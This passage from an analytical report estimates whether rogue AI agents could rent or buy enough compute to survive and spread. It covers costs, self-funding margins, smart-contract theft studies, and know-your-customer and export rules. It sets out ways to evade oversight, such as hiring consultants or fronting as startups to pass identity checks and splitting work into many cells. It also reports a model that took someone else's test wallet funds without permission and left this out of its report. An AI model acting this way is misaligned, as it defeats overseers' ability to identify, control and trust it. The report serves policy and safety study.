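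The pipeline could still produce 15,000 tokens a second in total, but only if it served about 9,000 agents at once. Their caches would have to share the 2.8 TB that the weights leave free, which is about 310 megabytes each. Even with a cache as compact as R1's, which is optimistic for a model fifteen times the size, each agent could keep only about 4,400 tokens of history, or about seven pages of text. Agents that work on long tasks need far more. With 32,000 tokens each, the machines have room for about 1,240 agents, total output drops to around 2,100 tokens a second, and the chips run at about 3 percent of capacity.

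Output also depends on connection speed. One gigabyte per second is normal in a data center, but most homes upload data much more slowly. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, which is 80 times slower than the data center connection, all 160 chips together would produce about 190 tokens a second.

A long pipeline is also fragile. If each of the twenty machines is available 99 percent of the time, all of them are available at once only about 82 percent of the time. If one host expels the agent, the whole model stops until the agent finds a replacement and copies half a terabyte of weights to it. The agent can keep spare machines ready, but it has to pay for them.

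A large model can therefore run on rented machines that are close together and well connected. Spreading it across distant machines with different owners would make it hardest to shut down, but would also make it slow. A weak agent avoids this trade-off because each copy fits on one or two machines and can run without the other copies.

### Training a new model

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The training time is then:

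5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² GPU-seconds, or about 350 million GPU-hours

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the job in about 145 days, while the sixteen chips that run R1 would take about 2,500 years. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the job would cost about $950 million regardless of the number of chips.

A developer also needs computing power to find out what to train. Epoch AI notes that most of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. An agent could skip some of this work by copying published methods, but developers publish few details of how they train their best models.

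Training also needs better connections between chips than inference does, because the chips must repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. Developers therefore usually train a model in one place, although some groups have trained smaller models over the internet.

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model from which it made R1, in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $7.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed attempts. Two thousand chips could do it in about two months, but sixteen would need twenty years. Training a model close to the frontier of late 2024 from scratch is therefore impractical for an agent with a few dozen chips, but feasible for one with about two thousand chips joined by fast links.

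### Improving a model that already exists

An agent that wants to become more capable does not have to start from nothing. It can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per token for every parameter in use. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as eight hundred novels, would take:

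6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 15 GPU-hours

Sixteen H100s could do this in an hour for about $42. Even if a poorly designed setup were ten times less efficient, the job would cost only a few hundred dollars.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training all of a model's parameters normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the parameter, the size of its next adjustment and a record of past adjustments. For R1, that is 10.7 TB, which takes at least 135 H100s to hold. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to reduce this, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so training can fit on about as many chips as are needed to run the model.

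Larger improvements take more compute. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek put the total at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $400,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Sixteen chips would take a little over a year to do this. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming, and the additional training took about a twentieth as much computing time as training V3.

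An agent can also improve the tools around the model, such as its instructions, its stored notes and the programs it can call, without changing the weights. It then pays only for tests. Suppose it tests new tools on 500 tasks and writes 200,000 tokens on each. At Ornn's $0.64 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b on an H100, the trial costs $64, plus the cost of reading the material for each task, which can be considerable.

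A weak agent with tens of thousands of dollars a month could therefore improve itself too, by repeatedly fine-tuning its model and refining its tools. How much it would gain is disputed, because both methods build on what the model learned in its original training. DeepSeek's engineers made large gains with R1, but they used hundreds of chips and started with a strong base model. There is no comparable evidence that an agent with a few dozen chips could keep making such gains until it caught up with developers that have a million.

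### How efficiency gains lower the figures

All of these figures fall as researchers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. If the trend continued, three years of progress would reduce the 350 million GPU-hours for a model like Grok 4 by very different amounts across that interval, as follows.

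| Halving time | GPU-hours after three years | Time on 2,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 58 million | 3.3 years | 420 years |
| 8 months | 15 million | 320 days | 110 years |
| 5 months | 2.4 million | 49 days | 17 years |

Sixteen chips are still far too few at any of these rates. An agent with 2,000 chips would need seven weeks to finish the job at the fastest rate and more than three years at the slowest.

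Small installations may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations from the same period on small models. Its experiments account for a gain of less than 100-fold, while the earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain. The paper attributes much of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this holds for future methods, the developers with the largest clusters will gain the most from them.

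Estimates for running a model vary even more. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Competition also lowers prices, as in the price war Phillips describes, so prices can fall faster than the computing power required. Better methods also do not shrink an existing model. R1 still takes up 671 GB at 8 bits, and an agent saves money only when somebody releases a smaller model that is as good.

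Agents may also use up the savings by doing more. Westenberg observes that it is not uncommon for an agent to use more computing power on one request than a chatbot used on hundreds in 2023.

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but they do not necessarily help a weak agent catch up with the frontier, because developers use the same methods on far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a fixed number of chips could do as much at the end of those two years as about eight times as many could at the start.

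## Whether an agent could earn what its compute costs

Permissionless money helps an agent only if the agent has some. To spread, an agent must cover the rent on its current compute and also save enough to set up somewhere else.

### When one installation can pay for another

Suppose one installation, such as sixteen H100s running a shared model, brings in r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. Starting another costs k dollars in deposits, advance rent and setup. If r is greater than c, one installation can fund a second after

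k / (r − c) hours

If c is $40 an hour, slightly less than the rent for sixteen H100s in October 2026, and r is $44 an hour, the installation clears $4 an hour. If k is one month's rent, or $29,200, the installation needs 7,300 hours, or about ten months, to pay for a second one.

With two installations, the agent would save money twice as fast as with one, so adding the third would take half as long as adding the second. Adding the fourth would take a third as long as adding the second. The last column of the table shows how long the agent would need to reach 670 installations, enough to run about 100,000 copies at once.

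| Income per hour | Margin over cost | Time to fund a second installation | Time to reach 670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.40 | 1% | 8.3 years | 59 years |
| $42 | 5% | 20 months | 12 years |
| $44 | 10% | 10 months | 6 years |
| $60 | 50% | 2 months | 14 months |
| $80 | 100% | 1 month | 7 months |

These times assume that every installation earns as much as the first and that nobody shuts any of them down. If hosts do, the population grows only if the average installation lasts longer than it takes to fund a new one. At a 10 percent margin, hosts would eventually eliminate the agent if they shut down installations after nine months on average. At a 100 percent margin, they would have to shut them down in less than a month.

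An agent with a small margin could also start losing money if rents rise. H100 rents rose by 35 percent between January and October 2026. A rise of that size would raise c from $40 to $54, and an agent earning $44 would lose $10 an hour unless it could charge its customers more.

### Competition from supervised agents

An agent selling ordinary work, such as writing code or answering customers' emails, competes with companies that run the same open-weight models on the same chips. If the work sells for $80 an hour and costs $40 to produce, one company can charge $70, and another can then charge $60. The price keeps falling until it barely covers the costs of the cheapest suppliers. This is why Qureshi doubts that self-sovereign agents would prosper in ordinary trade.

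The agent's costs may also be higher than its competitors'. In October 2026, a company paying the average transaction price could run sixteen H100s for about $44 an hour, while an agent paying the median advertised price would spend about $56. The agent would lose more than $12 an hour if it matched the price of a competitor selling at cost. Many customers would also want an invoice and someone they could sue if the work went wrong.

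Unlike a company, however, a rogue agent pays no staff, taxes or investor returns. That might leave it a small profit at a price where companies only break even. It could also run indefinitely without a profit, which few investors would tolerate, but then it could not pay for new installations.

To earn much more than its costs, an agent needs income that law-abiding competitors can't or won't pursue, such as the proceeds of crime or money people give it because it is an AI.

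### Vending machines, shops and trading

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, has run several experiments in which a model manages a business. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

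Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Undercutting like this drives income towards cost.

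These balances are small, but they compare well with the cost of computing. An agent sharing sixteen H100s with about 150 others costs roughly $213 a month, or $2,600 a year. An unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports an average balance of $5,634 for the open-weight model GLM-5.1 and an output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. At the $0.64 per million tokens that Ornn calculated for the smaller gpt-oss-120b, that output would cost $38 to $64, plus the cost of reading incoming messages. If real businesses were like the simulation, weak agents could earn enough to cover their computing costs.

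Agents have so far done worse running real businesses. Andon Labs and Anthropic put a model in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. In a similar experiment at a newspaper's offices, the model started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it went broke after purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says reporters contributed to the losses by manipulating it into giving away its stock.

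Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent based on Google's Gemini model $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-time setup costs. The agent secured permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and some canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee attributed the mistakes to the agent forgetting earlier orders because of its limited context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

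In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, received $100,000 and a shop with a lease of $7,500 a month. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent accounts for $30,000 of that. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

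A rogue agent would be unlikely to open a gift shop, and working entirely online would avoid the rent and most of the wages. But these agents had help that a rogue agent would lack. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and supplied its money and payment card. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is also the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that an agent without a sponsor would do better, although newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

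Trading cryptocurrency suits a rogue agent better, since it needs no premises, staff or customers. Marino and Juels say that agents already trade and bet on prediction markets, but an agent can trade without making a profit. It can beat the market only at other traders' expense, and those traders can use the same models with more capital and faster connections.

A trading agent also has to protect its funds. The agent aixbt lost $100,000, enough to pay for 2,500 hours on the $40-an-hour installation. The cause of the loss is disputed. According to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, a person affiliated with the project said that an intruder had entered a control dashboard and queued instructions there, and that nobody had tricked the model.

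### Stealing from smart contracts

The best evidence that an agent could earn more than its computing costs comes from theft. Smart contract code is often public, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to withdraw other people's funds. In a late-2025 study from Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a research training program, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could take this way. They ran every attack on a simulated copy of a blockchain, so no real money moved.

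They first tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Because a model's training data might have described some of these attacks, they separately counted the attacks that took place after each model's training data ended. In these later attacks, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds by exploiting 19 flaws. Two of the flaws accounted for 92 percent of the value, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

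The $4.6 million does not measure profit, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were flawed, whereas a thief has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one. They therefore ran a second test on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The average flaw brought in $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, for a profit of $109.

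That is a margin of about 6 percent. An installation costing $40 an hour with the same margin would need about sixteen months to fund a second one. It would also run out of targets. The 2,849 contracts were all the ones that had appeared on one blockchain over six months and passed the researchers' filters, including a minimum of $1,000 in tradable funds. The $3,694 works out to about $616 a month, enough for fifteen hours on sixteen H100s. A thief could also search other blockchains and older contracts, so the total available is certainly larger, but repeating the same search would not bring in the same money again.

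Other people also found both flaws. A well-meaning hacker rescued the funds exposed by one and returned them to their owners. Four days after the AI agent found the other, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. Competition thus limits income from crime too, because only the first thief to exploit a flaw gets the money.

Xiao and colleagues expect attacks to become more profitable. The median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models, and better filters would avoid wasting money on sound contracts. The simulated takings from attacks in 2025 doubled every 1.3 months over a year. That trend is probably a poor guide to future income, since it depends heavily on which models exploited the two most valuable flaws, and Xiao and colleagues expect it to level off. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet…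 on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit 72 percent of vulnerable contracts in a test. This rate also covers only flawed contracts, so it leaves out the cost of finding them.

Developers can use the same models to find flaws before they release a contract. If they do so routinely, thieves will have fewer targets as searches get cheaper. But a single flaw can still be very lucrative, so average profits understate what a lucky agent might make. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

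### Tokens with a following

An agent can also become rich because people find it interesting. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Marino and Juels, the wallet held a meme token called GOAT, and the agent's promotion of the token raised the value of its holding to more than $1 million. A meme token is a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or in the hope that its price will rise, and it doesn't give holders a share of any business's income.

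At $40 an hour, $1 million would run an installation for nearly three years. But the holding was worth that much only at the current price, and an agent that sold a large share of a thinly traded token would push the price down. The money also came from people who bought the token because they expected others to want it. Truth Terminal benefited from being a novelty, and a thousand agents promoting a thousand tokens would compete for the same public's attention and savings. The case shows that an agent can attract a large sum without doing useful work, but it is weak evidence of how much the next agent to try would receive.

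Publicity would be a mixed blessing for a rogue agent. A following brings in money, but it also shows investigators which wallet to trace.

### The test wallet at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 26 June one of its models had used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* identifies it as a GPT-5.6 Sol model in internal training. OpenAI had asked it to update a cryptocurrency trading application and run the code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running code there requires a small fee in test tokens, but OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any it found.

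The model first tried to get free test tokens from services that offer them to developers. When this failed, it searched for wallets whose recovery phrases, which work as passwords, were public. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model checked 362 addresses before it found one with enough tokens. In its internal reasoning, the model concluded that it was allowed to use the wallet because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It paid the fee and completed the task, but did not mention the wallet in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs.

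This is evidence about a model's willingness to steal. A model that lacked funds for its task looked for somebody else's, took them without asking and left this out of its report. Nobody had told it to steal, and it did so for a routine programming job. Still, it justified the theft partly on the grounds that the tokens were worthless, so it might have behaved differently with real money. Schenck (2026), in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*, remarks that this is less scandalous than an agent ordering itself new GPUs.

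The incident provides almost no evidence about whether an agent could earn money. Sepolia tokens have no value outside testing, so the wallet could not have paid for any computing time. Real money in a wallet with a public recovery phrase would probably disappear quickly, because anyone could take it. The model was also running on OpenAI's hardware at OpenAI's expense, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying to fund itself.

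### Money or access

A weak agent can survive on very little money. At 20 tokens a second, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b costs roughly $34 a month. A few odd jobs or a small gift would cover this, as long as somebody is willing to run the model for it. Growth is much harder to pay for, because the agent needs a steady margin over its costs. The simulated vending business earned a steady margin, but the real shops lost money, and the search for new flaws in smart contracts barely broke even.

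Most weak agents, then, would probably find money harder to get than access. Cryptocurrency lets such an agent keep and spend what it earns, but it does not give customers a reason to pay the agent more than they would pay a supervised competitor.

A single large theft would reverse this. The most valuable simulated attack in Xiao and colleagues' study took $3.5 million, enough to rent about 1,900 H100s for a month at $2.50 an hour each. The $120 million stolen from Balancer would pay for about 66,000. An agent with that much money would be limited by how many chips anyone would rent to it.

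## Who owns large data centers and whether money gets an agent in

A few companies own most of the chips that a rich agent would want to rent. Whether those companies would turn it away depends on how they treat customers, which can't be determined from ownership figures alone.

### Ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rent abroad. The estimates draw on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they miss some owners.

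Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the 29 percent that hyperscalers don't own came to nearly 6 million. The other owners' holdings more than doubled while their share fell, because the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. Running 100,000 weak agents takes about 10,700 H100s, or 0.2 percent of those holdings. Chinese companies hold about a million of the 6 million, and xAI had about 550,000 in its two data centers in Memphis. Much of the rest belongs to neoclouds such as CoreWeave and to many smaller owners.

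The companies that own the chips often don't use them. All the hyperscalers except Meta rent out part of their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they run on. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its own Gemini models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025, if new chips take three months to install. The rest goes to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, social media recommendation systems, and many other uses.

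Outsiders can therefore get in even though ownership is concentrated. Renting to outsiders is a large part of most hyperscalers' business, and a newcomer with valid documents needs only one of them to accept it. The owner may not deal with the user directly. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, so two contracts separate the chips' owner from their user.

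An agent might also fail to get chips because other customers have already booked them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

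But even then, the amount left for everyone else would grow nearly twelvefold in two and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long without an economic transformation.

### What a provider can see and stop

The argument needs data center owners to be accountable, meaning that they can tell who is using their machines, notice misuse and stop it. They are much better at stopping misuse than at noticing it or identifying users.

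Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that a provider bills by the hour, so it already knows how many chips a customer has used and for how long. It also knows how the chips are connected, because the customer specifies this in the order. These facts help indicate whether the customer is training a model or running one.

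Providers ordinarily do not look at a customer's code or data, and many advertise this privacy. Some offer confidential computing, which uses the sealed trusted execution environments described earlier to make looking technically impossible. A provider can ask what the machines are for, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answer is hard to verify.

To a cloud provider, a rogue agent answering customers' emails on sixteen H100s would look much like a startup doing the same work. The provider would probably need a tip to tell them apart, perhaps from the victim of an attack launched from its machines or from investigators following the agent's payments.

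Once the provider knows about the agent, it can shut the agent out. Because it rents out its chips, it can withdraw access at any time, which a company that had sold them could not do. Confidential computing hides what is running on a machine but doesn't stop the provider from turning the machine off.

### A proposal to identify large customers

When Egan and Heim wrote, no US law required cloud companies to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI chips. They proposed that the government require it, as it does of banks. One aim was to stop Chinese military organizations from renting chips that export controls prevented them from buying. Another was to give the government early warning of dangerous models. They discuss rogue AI only in a footnote, where they imagine a model seeking more computing power to copy itself, like a computer worm, and recommend making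 sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

Customers above a certain size would have to provide proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. They would also have to name their beneficial owners, the people who own at least a quarter of the company or exercise substantial control over it, and give those people's home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check this information against government registries, ask what the computing power was for and look into anyone the customer rented it out to. It would report high-risk customers to the government. Possible warning signs include funds of unclear origin, so an agent funded by cryptocurrency might have to explain where its money came from as well as prove its identity.

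The scheme would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim measure in total operations. They suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, so that the checks affect only a handful of customers. Outside estimates of that amount are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long rented H100s would take to reach the threshold at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the rate assumed above for a well-run training job.

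| H100s rented | Monthly rent at $2.74 an hour | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $32,000 | 99 years |
| 2,000 | $4 million | 9.5 months |
| 10,700 | $21 million | 54 days |
| 100,000 | $200 million | 6 days |

A weak agent on sixteen chips would never come close to the threshold, and an agent training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would reach only about a fifth of it. The 10,700 chips that run 100,000 weak agents would nominally exceed it, but Egan and Heim designed the scheme for developing models and leave open how to treat computing power used to run them. The scheme would therefore catch an agent that tried to train a frontier model but miss most of what a weaker agent might do.

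Egan and Heim accept this limit because checking everyone would produce too much information and burden the industry. That burden could be large, judging by financial institutions, which spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

That experience also suggests that some customers would try to evade reporting. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began to split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A customer could likewise divide a large computing job among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to spot this, but note that antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. The rules would also need enforcement, since US banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in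 1985.

### The law at the end of 2026

CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by a digital rights group, summarizes a rule the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to find out which customers were foreign and record those customers' names, addresses, internet addresses and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

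This rule would have allowed payment in cryptocurrency but tied the wallet to a name, which investigators need to trace an agent's payments to its hosts. CDT supported the goal but objected that forcing companies to hand over customer data without a subpoena conflicted with federal privacy law. The department appears never to have finalized the rule.

Congress and the Commerce Department then concentrated on China's access to chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as their shipment. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the Senate had not passed it by November.

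BIS issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center abroad has needed a license if they know the data center gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit corresponds to 758 H100s. At 150 agents per sixteen chips, that many H100s could run about 7,000 weak agents.

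Sellers have to find out how a data center's operator checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through intermediaries and that an operator may need permission for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve restricted companies.

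The new rule wouldn't stop most rogue agents that work through a human or a company. It restricts customers by nationality, so a company with Portuguese owners, for example, passes whether a person or a program directs it. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

Still, the rule may make it harder for an anonymous customer to rent computing power abroad. An operator that can't identify its customers' owners will have trouble buying chips, so it has a reason to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know more about their customers' customers than existing contracts allow, which suggests that many don't have this information today.

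The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the additional authority. A company that loses business under the new rule might cite both facts in a court challenge.

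Congress may impose further controls on the chips themselves. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, said they would include tagging exported chips to show which country they are in.

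Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a broader case for tracking in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced chips to uranium and want governments to know reliably where the chips are, to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. But chips, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet, so a government could know the location of every chip in a data center without knowing who was renting them. Hendrycks and colleagues list verifying customer information among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

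### Access through people and companies

An agent can get around an identity check by paying a person who can pass it. With $2 million a month, it could rent 1,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour. It could hire a consultant to run a small AI company, which would rent the chips and give the agent access. The company would be properly registered, and the consultant's passport would be real. The consultant may even believe that the client emailing instructions is a human entrepreneur.

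A new company renting machines for an AI agent would not look strange to a cloud provider. Companies often rent machines on behalf of clients, and many AI startups are new, spend heavily on chips and have little to show for it yet. The provider also wants the business. Alternatively, the agent could become a client of an established company that runs software for others. Then nobody would need to set up a new company or lie to the provider. If identity checks rely on documents, an agent with enough money can pay people who have them to help.

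Cryptocurrency plays a limited but important part by letting the agent pay the consultant. The consultant probably converts the cryptocurrency at an exchange that checks his identity, then pays the provider from an ordinary bank account. The agent needs permissionless money only to pay the consultant, and everything after that depends on a person whom banks and the provider can identify.

This dependence on people is the main reason to doubt that the method works on a large scale. Investigators can trace and question a consultant. If the provider asks who the company's beneficial owners are, he has to name a person, although no human controls the company, and somebody may discover the lie by asking him what the business is for. He can also keep the money, since the agent can't sue him, or report the agent if he discovers that it is an AI.

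Large customers attract attention, too. Renting 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.4 billion a year. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Anthropic spent a little over 40 percent of that. An unknown company spending $2.4 billion would be one of the industry's larger customers, and suppliers, lenders and journalists would want to know whose money it was.

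The agent could instead spread the chips over a hundred companies with 1,000 each. If each company had a 5 percent chance of being exposed in any month, the agent would lose about five companies a month, and its chance of losing none in a given month would be about 0.6 percent. One exposed company might also lead investigators to others, for example through payments from the same wallet.

An agent running thousands of separate copies of a weak model might tolerate these losses and replace companies as it lost them. The losses would be much harder to tolerate for an agent training a frontier model, because training requires chips that are close together. That agent could split its order among the hundred companies only if they all rented in the same building, where the provider is most likely to notice that they are connected.

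Intermediaries can still be useful to an agent. The provider has the consultant's name on file from the first day, but nobody has a reason to look it up until something goes wrong. An agent that needed 1,000 chips for two months could be finished by then.

### A disagreement from 2024

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people worried about AI were paying too little attention to systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The post prompted an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate, about whether such a system could buy computing power.

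One commenter thought it would be hard to stop rogue agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. The commenter also expected agents to become easier to detect and shut down as they did more work. Another pointed out that agents spending large amounts of money would have to fool the police and everyone else who might become suspicious.

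Hjalmar Wijk disagreed about how easy it would be to keep AI agents from getting GPUs. He wrote that there were many untracked GPUs around the world, both gaming cards and data center chips, and that he could buy or rent them in many places with "extremely minimal KYC" (customer identity checks). He thought that if agents could also recruit people to buy chips or front for them as AI startups, keeping them from getting any GPUs would take an enormous effort. Even if the United States and its allies cracked down, other countries might have laxer rules. He expected agents to survive by operating in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, as insurgent groups and hacker networks have done.

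A third participant reported renting three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. Those 24 chips are more than enough to run DeepSeek-R1. The earlier estimate that ordinary links between machines are fast enough to run a 10-trillion-parameter model comes from the same exchange.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Wijk argued that eliminating rogue agents entirely might be difficult even with a concerted effort. He did not claim that they could get 5 percent of the world's GPUs or compete with well-funded companies. He thought that the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled new chips more carefully. He also agreed that causing significant damage would probably require much greater capabilities or many more resources.

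However, agents could fall well short of 5 percent and still survive. About 0.1 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 would be roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 150,000 weak agents at the rate used above. Neither side estimated how many chips an agent could keep while others were trying to find it, which depends on how quickly checks catch a determined buyer.

These were informal comments. Since then, chips have become scarcer and more expensive to rent, and the November 2026 rule gives overseas data centers a reason to check who their customers are. But owners other than the hyperscalers also have many more chips than they did in 2024, and no US rule yet requires a provider to identify a domestic customer who wants 24 chips.

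### How well checks have worked against Chinese buyers

The best available evidence of how well checks on large orders work comes from US restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Since 2022, well-funded buyers have had strong reasons to get around these restrictions and have often used intermediaries to try.

Many of these buyers rented chips. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rented about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center. The deal was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer. The chips were newer and faster than the H100, and their combined power was nearly seven times the limit that BIS has since set.

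Large companies also rented chips. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, and that Chinese companies had been using restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services since at least 2023.

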